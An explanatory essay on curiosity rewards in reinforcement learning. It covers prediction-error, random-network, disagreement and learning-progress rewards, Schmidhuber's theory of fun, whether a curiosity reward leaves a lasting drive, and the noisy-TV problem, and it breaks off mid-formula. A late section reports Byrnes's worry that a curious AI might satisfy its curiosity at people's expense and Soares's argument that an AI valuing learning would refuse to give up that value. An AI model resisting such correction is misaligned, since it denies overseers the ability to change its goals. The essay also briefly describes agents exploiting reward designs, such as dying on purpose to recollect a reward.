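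With camera images, even defining the prediction takes some care. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict every pixel, and the leaves don't matter to it anyway. Their solution was to train a network to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken. The network has no incentive to keep track of things that the agent can't influence, so the agent predicts the network's features and not the pixels. With this as its only reward, an agent got through a good part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

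*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in what the agent is predicting, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a good reason to explore, so the method tries to isolate it by training one network to copy a fixed random network. This removes the second and third causes, because the fixed network's output depends only on the observation and the copying network is capable of matching it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are very hard to find, an agent with only this curiosity reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. When the game's score was also rewarded, the best agent often found 22. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the method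 by drawing the target outputs from a normal distribution, which is meant to make the reward more consistent.

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) addresses outcomes that are predictable in principle but too difficult to predict in practice. A robot arm rewarded for prediction error might play with a bunch of keys forever, because it will never learn to predict where each key goes. The paper's agent instead trains five models on different samples of its experience and is rewarded when their predictions disagree. With enough data, the models all predict the same average outcome, and the reward fades. Disagreement doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can calculate it before acting. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the method to autonomous driving and compares it with the two error-based rewards.

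These researchers knew about learning progress but chose not to use it, for practical reasons. In 2017 Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it, and a year later Burda and colleagues called such methods hard to scale up. An agent has to compare two versions of its model on the same inputs, which takes a lot of computation when the model is a large network and the inputs are images. Prediction error, random-network error and disagreement take less computation, but they estimate how much an agent has left to learn rather than how much it is learning. Learning progress has been more successful as a way to choose among goals. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) describes this use as well studied in both machines and people.

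### Combining curiosity with a task

To make an agent curious and useful at once, a designer usually adds the two rewards, with a weight $\beta$ on curiosity:

$$r = r_{task} + \beta\, r_{curiosity}$$

Suppose a delivery robot can earn 1 point by delivering a parcel or a curiosity reward of 4 by exploring a new corridor. If the curiosity reward is given a weight of 0.1, exploring is worth 0.4, and the robot keeps delivering. If the weight is 0.5, exploring is worth 2, and the robot explores instead. It will return to delivering when the corridor is familiar enough for the unweighted curiosity reward to fall below 2.

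The right weight for a curiosity reward is hard to find because the reward's size varies between environments and usually shrinks during training. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the reward by a running estimate of how much its totals vary.

They also count curiosity rewards across lives but count the score only within a life. If curiosity rewards stopped counting when the agent died, it would avoid difficult jumps towards unexplored rooms, because by failing it would lose all the curiosity reward it could still earn. If the score counted across lives, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and do it again. The agent therefore estimates the future total of each reward separately and adds the estimates.

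### Schmidhuber's theory of fun

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, argues that fun is the reward a learner gets for improving its model of the world. In its ideal form, his design works like this:

1. The agent acts, and stores every action, observation and reward in its history.
2. It counts the bits that its current model needs to reproduce the history. The count includes the length of the model and a correction for everything the model gets wrong.
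3. A learning algorithm searches for a better model of the same history.
4. The agent counts the bits that the new model needs.
5. The saving becomes the agent's curiosity reward, and a separate controller learns to choose actions that lead to more of it.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. Suppose a red box shows 1,000 dots, each black or white. An agent that sees no pattern needs 1,000 bits to record them. It then finds that the colours alternate, with 10 exceptions. If the rule takes 40 bits and each exception takes 10 bits to locate, the agent now needs only 140 bits, and its reward is the 860 bits it saved. A blue box with 1,000 random dots takes 1,000 bits to record both before and after learning, so the agent gets no reward. The controller can't know what pattern the next red box will contain,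 but it only has to learn to open it.

Counting the model's length prevents a model that only memorised the history from looking perfect. Using the same history for the old and new models avoids counting it as progress when an agent walks from a noisy room into a quiet corridor. The move adds easy observations to the history, but both models are evaluated on them.

An agent that sits in the dark soon has nothing left to compress, and white noise can't be compressed at all, so both bore an agent that is rewarded for learning. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical program, but a very short program can calculate them, so the same data can be dull for one agent and very rewarding for another.

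Practical versions check only part of the history, because it keeps growing. The reward may also arrive late. Suppose a robot opens a red box at noon and its learning algorithm finds the pattern at midnight, while the robot is charging. The controller has to attribute the reward to opening the box rather than to plugging in the charger.

Schmidhuber applies the theory to music, jokes, art and science, mostly through examples. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, he describes learning to juggle and noticing in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress. He also separates beauty from interestingness, which correspond to the level of error and its rate of change, respectively. A face is beautiful to an observer who needs few bits to describe it, but interesting only while the number of bits is falling.

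Schmidhuber's theory is narrower than those of Joffily and Coricelli or Van de Cruys. He explicitly leaves out the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that reminds someone of their first kiss, because he attributes these to other rewards. His theory therefore doesn't need to explain why a predictable injection hurts. It predicts that people will stop enjoying learning when they stop improving, and he proposed testing this on volunteers. People enjoyed doing well at Chew and colleagues' cursor game even when they weren't improving, so compression progress can't be the only source of fun.

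### Going where error falls fastest

The robot that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner designed keeps a running record of its errors in each kind of situation, without having to re-describe its whole past. It sorts situations into kinds by itself.

At first, the robot treats all its experiences as one region. Each experience consists of what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. When a region has collected about 250 experiences, the robot splits it in two. It considers cuts along each sensor and motor setting, for example "sounds above this pitch" and "sounds below it", and keeps the cut that makes the outcomes within each half most alike. Every region has its own predictor, trained only on experiences from that region, and its own list of squared errors.

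The robot then calculates progress in each region as

$$L_n = \bar{e}_{n-15} - \bar{e}_n$$

where $\bar{e}_n$ is the average of roughly the last 25 errors in the region, and $n$ counts the predictions the robot has made there. Since $n$ doesn't advance while the robot is elsewhere, it can leave a region for an hour and later resume the comparison where it stopped. To act, the robot lists some possible actions, finds the region that each belongs to, and picks the one whose region has shown the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead, so that it keeps collecting information about other regions.

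Suppose the robot has three regions to choose from.

| Region | Average error 15 predictions ago | Average error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Learnable | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Random | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |

The robot chooses the learnable region, whereas a robot rewarded for prediction error would choose the random one. The progress of 0.2 in the random region is due to chance and doesn't yet affect the choice. But if practice brings the error in the learnable region down to 1 and it stays there, progress there drops to zero, and the random region's 0.2 becomes the highest score. Averaging over more errors would make these chance fluctuations smaller, but the robot would take longer to detect real progress.

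Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner tested the design on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. The robot had to predict its distance from a toy. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Sounds in another range made the toy stop, and the distance then depended on the robot's wheel speeds in a way that took longer to learn. Sounds in the remaining range made the toy move at random. After at first trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and then on those that made it stop. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random.

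Over 100 simulations, the curious robot learned the harder relationship about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random. The curious robot eventually devoted 85% of its actions to the useful sounds, compared with 33% for the random one, which probably explains much of the difference. The benefit should therefore be larger in a world where fewer things are worth learning, provided the robot can still find them.

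Researchers also put a real robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. They didn't reward it for biting or hitting. In 200 simulated runs based on the real robot's data, it always reached a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and in 78% of runs it reached a period of repeatedly hitting the other one. It usually tried biting in all directions before it discovered that it had to face the toy. About a third of the runs followed the full sequence that the researchers had identified, from looking around to successful biting and hitting.

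### Why reward an agent for getting worse?

Suppose a robot has learned to open a drawer and then spends a week on other skills. When it tries the drawer again, its average error has risen from 1 to 4, so its learning progress is −3. A robot that seeks progress will now avoid the drawer more than anything else, although it could learn a lot there. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend ignoring the sign, as Ten and colleagues did in the monster game:

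$$L = |E_{old} - E_{new}|$$

The drawer then scores 3, and the robot returns to it. The rule also helps when the world changes, for example when someone replaces the drawer with one that slides differently. Lintunen and colleagues describe an agent called CURIOUS that follows this rule, choosing goals at which its success is rising or falling. The robot dog had a separate predictor for each region, so practice in one region could not overwrite what it had learned in another. It therefore needed the rule less, though separate predictors don't help when the world changes.

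Chartouny and colleagues think the absolute value also describes people better. In one experiment they cite, people gave exploratory responses about 5% of the time while a task was stable. Within three or four trials of an unannounced change, the figure rose to 40%, then slowly returned to 5%. This shows that people explore when their errors rise, but several other rules would produce the same behaviour, including a reward for surprise. In an arithmetic study they also cite, absolute progress explained people's behaviour and pupil size better than signed progress did. They conclude that there is no standard formula for learning progress and that researchers should compare the candidates on the same task.

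Absolute progress ignores the sign of the change in error, so it rewards forgetting as well as learning. If the robot forgets how to open the drawer and then relearns it, its error goes from 1 to 4 and back to 1. Signed progress adds up to −3 + 3 = 0, so the robot gets no net reward. Absolute progress adds up to 3 + 3 = 6, so the robot gets more reward than if it had never forgotten. Whether an agent could learn to exploit this depends on whether it can influence what it forgets.

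Taking the absolute value also means that the reward no longer matches valence as the theories of feeling describe it. On all the theories that tie valence to falling error, the robot's return to the drawer begins with a bad experience, because its error is much higher than before. But under this reward, the same rise in error makes the robot seek out the drawer. Similarly, a pianist who finds that she plays an old piece worse than she used to can feel both annoyed and determined to practise. This kind of reward could be a reasonable model of the determination but not of the annoyance.

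### A robot that tracks its own errors

Of the designs here, the one in *Tracking Emotions* is the most explicitly connected to valence. The paper describes a simulated robot that moves a camera above a desk and learns which motor commands produce which views. The robot has nine goals, each a typical view that it tries to reach. For each goal, it keeps a list of its latest 10 to 50 errors and fits a straight line to them. A falling line counts as a good sign, and the robot stays with that goal. When the line flattens or rises, the robot switches to the goal whose error is falling fastest.

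Every 40 steps, the robot also tests its predictions on the same 200 camera positions. If its overall error is rising, it makes its movements more random and judges each goal on a longer list of errors. If the error is falling, it does the opposite.

The paper motivates this design with Carver and Scheier's proposal that feelings depend on the difference between actual and expected progress. But the robot never learns how much progress to expect. It compares the slope of the line with a fixed threshold near zero, so it implements the simpler theory, in which valence is the rate at which error falls. To implement Carver and Scheier's proposal, it would have to learn how fast its error on each goal usually falls. Because each goal has its own list, the design also follows Van de Cruys's rule that errors should only be compared within one kind of input.

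The errors in the nine lists are also unusual in that each is the distance between the goal and the view that the robot's model predicts, not the view that the camera then records. The error on a goal could therefore fall because the model wrongly predicts that the robot will get closer to it. The test on 200 fixed positions is much closer to true learning progress, since it compares old and new models on the same inputs, but the robot uses the result to decide how much to vary its behaviour, not to choose goals. This resembles the role of valence in Joffily and Coricelli's model, where rising free energy makes the agent less sure of its current estimate.

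The researchers compared eight versions of the robot, with five runs each. The best one adjusted the randomness of its movements, let its goals shift with experience and made an entirely random movement 3% of the time. The worst did none of these. But all eight versions chose their goals by the slope of their errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether this emotion-like rule is better than choosing goals at random.

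### How closely do the rewards match the theories of feeling?

A reward for prediction error nearly reverses the theories of valence. When an agent walks from a quiet corridor, where its error is 2, into a noisy room, where its error is 8, Joffily and Coricelli's measure is −6, but the agent's reward rises from 2 to 8. The random-network and disagreement rewards are also highest where the agent knows least. Disagreement is somewhat related to affective inference theory, though, which identifies valence with the expected fall in error. When several models disagree, more data will usually bring their predictions closer, so disagreement roughly predicts improvement. The region-based robot is closer to that theory because it chooses actions by the progress it expects, assuming that a region's latest progress will continue.

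Learning progress and compression progress have the right sign but cover less than the theories do. A designer who wanted an agent to seek relief or food would therefore have to add other rewards.

The six reward formulas also lack an expected rate of progress, which the comparative theories need. *InDRiVE* comes close to adding one by subtracting a running average from its curiosity signals, so that a steady signal soon earns no reward. But these signals measure error and disagreement, not improvement.

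Reinforcement learning supplies the missing expectation in another way. Suppose an agent's only reward is learning progress, and it expects to reduce its error by 3 but reduces it by 2. If its estimate of later rewards does not change, its reward prediction error is 2 − 3 = −1, which is also the valence given by Van de Cruys's comparative formula. His theory and Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness as reward prediction error therefore agree for this agent, but not for one rewarded with food or points.

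The agreement also shows how such an agent's motivation could differ from its feelings. If it learns at exactly the rate it expects, its reward prediction error is zero, and on both theories it feels neither good nor bad. But it still receives a reward of 3 at each step, so it will keep choosing this activity over one with a reward of 1.

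## Does a curiosity reward leave a lasting drive in the trained agent?

A curiosity reward is part of the program that trains an agent, while a drive is a disposition of the agent itself. Deleting the code that calculates the reward doesn't change the agent's weights, and its behaviour stays the same at first. Whether the agent has a drive depends on what it does from then on.

Suppose a household robot received a reward for learning progress during training, and spent much of its time opening drawers and predicting how far they would slide. Its owner then removes the reward and wants it to tidy up, but it still opens drawers. It may have a drive to learn, but it may also just have a habit of opening drawers, or it may have found that it can put things away in them.

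### Five tests for a drive

Five questions would help the owner to find out which it is:

1. Does the behaviour persist without the reward? A robot with a drive keeps opening drawers, but so does one with a habit.
2. Does it transfer to new things? A robot that seeks learning should also investigate its first coffee machine.
3. Will the robot pay for it? It should sometimes give up points for tidying in order to learn something.
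4. Does it depend on what the robot already knows? The robot should lose interest in a drawer it can predict perfectly, and regain it if someone fits new runners.
5. Does the robot take other steps to get it? It might fetch the key to a locked cabinet, even though it learns nothing from fetching keys.

The first test is too easy if the owner also stops changing the robot's weights, because its dispositions then can't change. In a harder version, the owner removes the reward, continues training the robot on tidying, and measures how long it keeps opening drawers.

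Animals do well on several of these tests. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe hungry rats that prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and rats that cross electrified grids to reach new places. They also cite evidence that animals don't explore merely because exploring has led to food. A signal that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal unless food keeps following it, but the chance to explore stays appealing without being paired with food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built the reward for exploring into the animal. If so, the reward stays on throughout the animal's life, so animal curiosity illustrates what a drive looks like but isn't evidence that a drive can outlast the reward that produced it.

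### How could a reward become a drive?

The simplest way for a curiosity reward to leave a lasting drive is through the agent's value estimates. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus for reaching a new area persists in the agent's value estimate after the area has stopped being new. Suppose an agent values a corridor at 4 because exploring it used to bring curiosity rewards, and values its task at 1. The rewards stop, and each further visit lowers the estimate for the corridor by 10%. The agent will make 14 more visits before the estimate falls below 1. If someone freezes the weights before these visits, the estimate stays at 4 and the agent prefers the corridor indefinitely.

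That is a habit, because the agent seeks a particular corridor rather than learning. A more general drive could develop if the agent trained in thousands of different buildings. No single corridor would then account for much of its reward, and the rewarded actions would be alike in that the agent learned from them. Training might strengthen whatever parts of the network respond to signs of something to learn. But it could equally strengthen a response to a simpler clue. For example, the agent might end up seeking buttons if everything learnable in training had them.

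### Why learning progress is a difficult thing to learn to seek

Suppose the robot's error on a drawer is 8 at first, then 5, 3, 2 and 2 after successive attempts. Its learning progress is 3, 2, 1 and 0. If an attempt at tidying is worth 1.5, the robot should practise with the drawer twice and then tidy up.

A policy that depends only on what the robot sees can't follow this plan, because the drawer looks the same on the third attempt as on the first. It can only learn how often to open drawers in general. During training, the robot appears to lose interest because the training program makes drawer-opening less likely as the reward fades. Only the training program responds to the robot's progress, so if the owner freezes the weights, the robot will go on opening drawers at whatever rate it had reached, however well it knows them.

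An agent could do better if it remembered its own predictions and how they turned out. Creus Castanyer and Romoff (2023) tried something similar with other curiosity rewards in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*. A bonus for rarely visited places shrinks with every visit, so the same place earns a different reward each time. Their agents received the statistics behind the bonus, such as visit counts, as an extra input. The same input then always went with the same reward, and the agents explored better in several kinds of environment. For learning progress, the equivalent would be to show the robot its recent errors on each object. It could then learn a general rule, such as "stay while the errors are falling", and keep following it with frozen weights. It would still need some way to learn without changing its weights, or it would make no more progress.

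The region-based robot that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner designed tracks its own learning progress, but it didn't learn to seek progress. Without the rule that sends it to the region with the most progress, it would have no basis for choosing one region over another.

### What remains when the reward is gone?

Several experiments come close to the first two tests, though they used other curiosity rewards. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, rewarding it only for prediction error, then ran it on later levels without further training. On level 3 it covered an average distance of 319, compared with 12 for an agent trained from scratch on that level for 1.5 million iterations. On level 2, which is set at night and looks very different, it covered 32, compared with 400 for an agent trained there from scratch.

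The behaviour therefore persisted and transferred to a level that looked similar. But it faded when training continued on level 3 with the same reward, and the agent's average distance fell from 319 to 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't get past and had little left to discover before that point, so it received almost no reward.

In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) wanted to give agents a tendency to explore that would carry over to new places. They rewarded the agents for reaching rarely visited states and for causing rare changes, such as opening a door. Without further training, these agents visited more than twice as many different positions in unfamiliar simulated homes as agents trained on other curiosity rewards.

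To achieve this, the researchers had to stop the reward from running out. Their reward depends on counts of what the agent has already seen, so it shrinks towards zero as the counts grow. Once every reward is zero, all behaviour is equally good, and continued training can leave the agent acting almost at random. They therefore reset the counts at random moments, so that familiar things were treated as new again. In one comparison, agents trained in a series of nearly empty rooms went on to ten other environments. Those trained with resets reached the goal in 11.4% of episodes, compared with 1.7% for those trained without them.

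A reward for learning progress also runs out when an agent has mastered its surroundings. If training continues after that, it may erase the disposition that the reward produced. A designer who wanted a lasting drive would have to stop training in time or keep providing new things to learn.

Parisi and colleagues also wanted their agents to find some objects interesting regardless of what the agents already knew. They point out that people still feel drawn to press a doorbell after pressing hundreds of them. This kind of interest is not a drive to learn, so an agent that has it fails the fourth test by design.

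Training on a new task can also remove what curiosity taught. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) finds that agents quickly lose earlier abilities in situations they don't meet early in the new training. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) describes how learning signals from the new task can overwrite exploratory skills. But results vary between environments. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), exploratory agents adapted well to new tasks in a simulated household but poorly in Crafter, a survival game. Pathak and colleagues found that curiosity training helped an agent learn a later task in a 3D maze, and that this agent did better than one trained on both rewards from the start.

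Parisi and colleagues avoided the forgetting by freezing the exploratory policy and adding its score for each action to the score from a new policy that learns the task. Suppose the old policy gives opening a door a score of 2 and walking past it a score of 0, and the new policy starts with 0 for both. The agent opens the door 88% of the time. If the new policy then learns a score of 5 for walking past, the agent opens the door only 5% of the time. The task outweighs the old disposition, which survives only because the researchers froze it.

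All these results could come from skills and habits. An agent that has learned to open doors will see more of a building than one that hasn't, whether or not it seeks anything new. To show a drive, researchers would have to find that agents give up other rewards to explore after the curiosity reward is removed.

A curiosity reward can certainly lower an agent's task score while the reward is active. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, report that adding a novelty reward greatly improved an agent's score in *Montezuma's Revenge* but made it much worse in *James Bond*, where the task's own rewards are easier to find. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends rewards that fade to zero as the agent comes to understand its surroundings, because a persistent one may pull the trained policy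 away from the best solution to the task. But an agent that gives up points for novelty while novelty is still rewarded is only maximising its total reward. A test for a lasting drive has to remove the curiosity reward and then check whether the agent still gives up points for novelty.

### When the person giving the rewards leaves

The closest thing to a direct test of whether a disposition outlives its reward involves approval rather than curiosity. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) wanted to explain why children keep the values they learned from their parents when the parents aren't there. Their simulated learner moves around a grid of 25 squares for 20 steps per episode. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, and each step forward subtracts 0.045 from its reward.

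After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver leaves and the learner continues to train. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops reaching the green square, because a walk of four squares used to earn 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 but now earns −0.18, so the learner does better by staying where it is. If the researchers had frozen its weights when the caregiver left, it would have kept reaching the green square.

A second learner also trains a separate network to predict the caregiver's reward. When the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions replace the missing reward. This learner went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep improving in new surroundings. After training with one obstacle, learners moved to grids with five. Those with the internal reward did better than learners with frozen weights and about as well as learners that still received the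 real reward. It is easier to recognise that reaching a green square is good than to plan a route to it, so the internal reward could transfer even where the learned routes did not. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that the method also preserved helpful behaviour in a version where the caregiver rewarded the learner for clearing another player's path.

The method failed when the network had too little training data. In one experiment, the network trained on a twelfth of the usual amount. After the caregiver left, the learner visited the green square less and less often, even as its internal reward rose. It had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly scored as good.

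So a disposition can outlast its reward, even under continued training, if the agent has an internal substitute for the reward. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the substitute themselves and programmed it to take over when the caregiver left, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. A substitute for learning progress would also need information about how much the agent is still learning. A network that predicted the reward only from the sight of a drawer would keep scoring drawers as rewarding long after the robot had mastered them.

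### Exploring without a curiosity reward

An agent can explore skillfully, and stop when it knows enough, without having a drive to explore. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents on two tasks and rewarded them only for success. In one task, the agent chooses between three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The machines stay the same for 30 rounds on average before new ones replace them. In the other, the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, and the map stays the same for several attempts.

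The table gives each agent's score on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

| Condition | Slot machines | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| Task lasts 30 rounds on average, long memory | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Task changes every round, long memory | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Task lasts 30 rounds on average, very short memory | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The slot-machine agent did better than two standard methods with built-in exploration when it had a long memory and the task lasted a long time. In a related test, an agent's choices were almost random at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. Without either memory or repetition, the agents did about as well as chance.

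Rentschler and Roberts also expected agents to explore only if their training counted rewards from later rounds. Ignoring those rewards lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41 on the frozen lake but made no appreciable difference with the slot machines. They think the agent explores as a side effect, because its choices vary when it has little evidence.

These agents would do well on the fourth test because they explore less as they learn more. The simplest explanation is that they explore because exploring has led to higher scores. One limitation is that they learned from recordings of random play, so they did not have to explore during training. This training method works when random play sometimes succeeds, but in a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it almost never does, the recordings would contain hardly any rewards.

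### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained an agent on learning progress, removed the reward and then tested whether a drive remained. Such an experiment would be feasible with current methods.

The agents would be placed in a simulated house full of gadgets that change from one episode to the next. Some would be easy to master, some would be hard, and some would behave randomly. One group of agents would receive points for tidying and a reward for learning progress, with a memory that includes their recent errors. A second group would have the same rewards but no memory. A third would receive only points for tidying. A fourth would get the same amounts of extra reward as the first, but at times unrelated to their learning. If the fourth group behaved like the first, the extra reward would have made the agents more active without making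 them seek progress.

The researchers would then remove the extra reward. They would freeze the weights of half the agents and train the others further on tidying alone. Finally, they would offer every agent gadgets it had never seen, some useful for tidying and some not. The three explanations of the robot and its drawers predict different results:

| What the agent has | New gadget, useful for tidying | New gadget, no use for tidying | Gadget it has mastered |
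|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of handling gadgets | Plays with it | Plays with it | Plays with it |
| An interest in information only as a means | Studies it | Ignores it | Uses it only for tidying |
| A drive for learning progress | Studies it | Studies it, even at some cost | Loses interest |

The middle column is the most informative. The researchers could measure how strong a drive is by offering the agent points to stay away from the useless gadget and raising the offer until it accepted. They would also need to make clear to the agent that the gadget was useless. Otherwise, it might study the gadget because such knowledge had often been useful before.

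### Do capable agents need a reward for curiosity?

The question of lasting drives matters less if designers have no reason to use curiosity rewards. Singh and colleagues show when designers do have a reason. They distinguish what a designer wants an agent to achieve from what the agent is rewarded for, and they search for the reward that best achieves the designer's goal.

In one simulation, a bird lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, which the bird can't see until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. A bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward gave the bird a little for eating and much more for doing things it hadn't done recently,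 and this bird ate 408.7.

The reward for eating fails because the bird plans badly. Its model of the world uses only what the bird observes now, so the bird expects to find worms where it found them before and gets stuck. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked could search well without a reward for exploring.

In another simulation, an agent lived among boxes that contained no food for the first half of its life. The best reward function the researchers found gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when a box was half-open. This led the agent to play with the boxes, so it was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. A simple reward for eating would have been enough for an agent with unlimited time to learn. Rewarding exploration therefore helps when agents lack the time, memory or planning ability to discover what exploring is good for.

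Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a curiosity reward to make "brain-like AGI" want to satisfy its curiosity. By this term he means a hypothetical AI that learns much as the human brain does and can do everything people can. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says he thinks that all of a person's desires come directly or indirectly from a reward function in the brain, and that programmers would have to write one for this kind of AI. He expects them to include curiosity because he thinks the AI could not learn successfully in a complex environment without it. He considers this dangerous, since the AI might satisfy its curiosity at people's expense. But he finds it plausible that designers could switch the reward off once the AI was intelligent enough to see for itself when information would be useful.

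Nate Soares, in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes investigating things from the drive that evolution gave people to make them investigate, and from the value people place on curiosity for its own sake. He thinks a capable AI will need to investigate things, but could do so by reasoning about what it needs to know, without the drive. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the website of a book Soares co-wrote, develops this argument using the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it finds something out before acting.

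For example, a delivery robot can take a side road, which always adds a 4-minute delay, or a main road, which adds no delay if it is clear and 10 minutes if it is blocked. The main road is equally likely to be clear or blocked. Without more information, the robot should take the side road and lose 4 minutes. If it checks the traffic first, it will lose nothing half the time and 4 minutes the other half, which averages 2. The information is worth 2 minutes, so the robot should check if that takes less than 2 minutes. If both roads always took the same time, the information would be worth nothing, and the robot wouldn't check.

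One objection is that people often can't tell in advance what will be useful. Someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity might find treasure. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* replies that an AI could notice how often such investigations pay off and adopt a policy of investigating when it takes little effort.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) supports the view that a curiosity reward is an imperfect substitute for this reasoning. It describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, an agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display goes dark, or keep the display, which shows random digits and colours. The paper proves that an agent that maximises a standard reward for surprise will always choose the display, even though it already knows how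 the display works. Some other rewards do better, such as a reward for total information gain, which always favours the more informative way of exploring if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent considers each of them possible, and later rewards count as much as early ones.

Byrnes and Soares disagree less than they seem to, because Byrnes is mainly concerned with how an AI becomes capable and Soares with what a capable AI needs. One commenter on Soares's post connects their views, saying that a superintelligent AI could plan to investigate things without being curious, but that curiosity rewards are an effective way for it to become superintelligent in the first place. Another says that robots that pool their experience might need very little curiosity even while learning. Rentschler and Roberts show that an agent can learn to explore from task rewards alone, but only in small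 tasks where random play sometimes succeeds.

If designers use curiosity rewards during training, the AI might keep a drive that it no longer needs. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* says that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about information, but suggests that it might later replace a curiosity drive with a more efficient calculation. It also argues that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued learning for its own sake would refuse to give up its curiosity, so the AI would replace the drive only if it valued learning as a means to something else.

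## What distracts an agent that is rewarded for curiosity?

An agent with a curiosity reward is drawn to whatever produces that reward, whether or not it is worth knowing about. In the standard example, called the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for prediction error can stay forever in front of a television showing random static, because it will never learn to predict the next picture.

### The agent and the television

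The noisy TV problem was known before it had that name. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it emerged quickly when agents rewarded for prediction error encountered randomness, and the first proposed solution was Schmidhuber's, which rewards an agent for improving its predictions.

Randomness can distract an agent that is rewarded for prediction error, even if its model improves. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the reward as the surprise of an observation, and points out that even with a perfect model, the average reward equals the entropy of the next observation. A television that jumps at random between 64 channels therefore yields 6 bits of reward per button press, however well the agent knows the television, while a familiar corridor yields none.

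Burda and colleagues then tested the effect of a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Without the television, agents with no curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning became drastically slower, although with enough training some agents still came to reach the goal consistently. The researchers hadn't noticed the problem in their experiments on ordinary video games, and had to design an environment to show it.

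One of the earlier remedies fails when the agent controls the channel. Pathak and colleagues had trained their agent to predict only features that help identify its own actions, so that it would ignore things like leaves in the wind. But pressing the button changes the picture, so the picture helps identify the action and is still among the features the agent predicts.

Agents can get distracted in this way even without a television. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, put agents in a chain of rooms where they could see only a small area in front of them. Whenever an agent turned, it saw something its model could not have predicted from the previous view. Agents rewarded for prediction error spent much of their time turning instead of crossing rooms, and the problem got worse as the environments got larger. With six rooms, they did barely better than agents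 with no curiosity reward. The rooms were not random, and an agent with a map in its memory could have predicted much of what it would see, but the model used only the current view and action.

Rewarding novelty solves part of the problem. If a television has only a few channels, an agent rewarded by the random-network method will get used to all of them. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a television showing endless new images could distract such an agent forever.

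### Learning Progress Monitoring

An agent rewarded for learning progress should lose interest in static, since it never gets better at predicting it. The difficulty has been to measure progress cheaply when the model is a large network. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which uses two networks:

1. The dynamics model $f$ predicts the next observation from the current observation $o$ and the agent's action $a$.
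2. The agent sees the actual next observation, $o'$, and calculates the logarithm of the mean squared error.
3. It stores this error in a short queue, along with the observation and action that led to it.
4. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on the agent's experience. The second network, the error model $g$, trains on the stored errors, which came from the dynamics model as it was before this update.
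5. From then on, the error model estimates how badly the previous dynamics model would have done in each situation.

The reward is the difference between that estimate and the current model's error:

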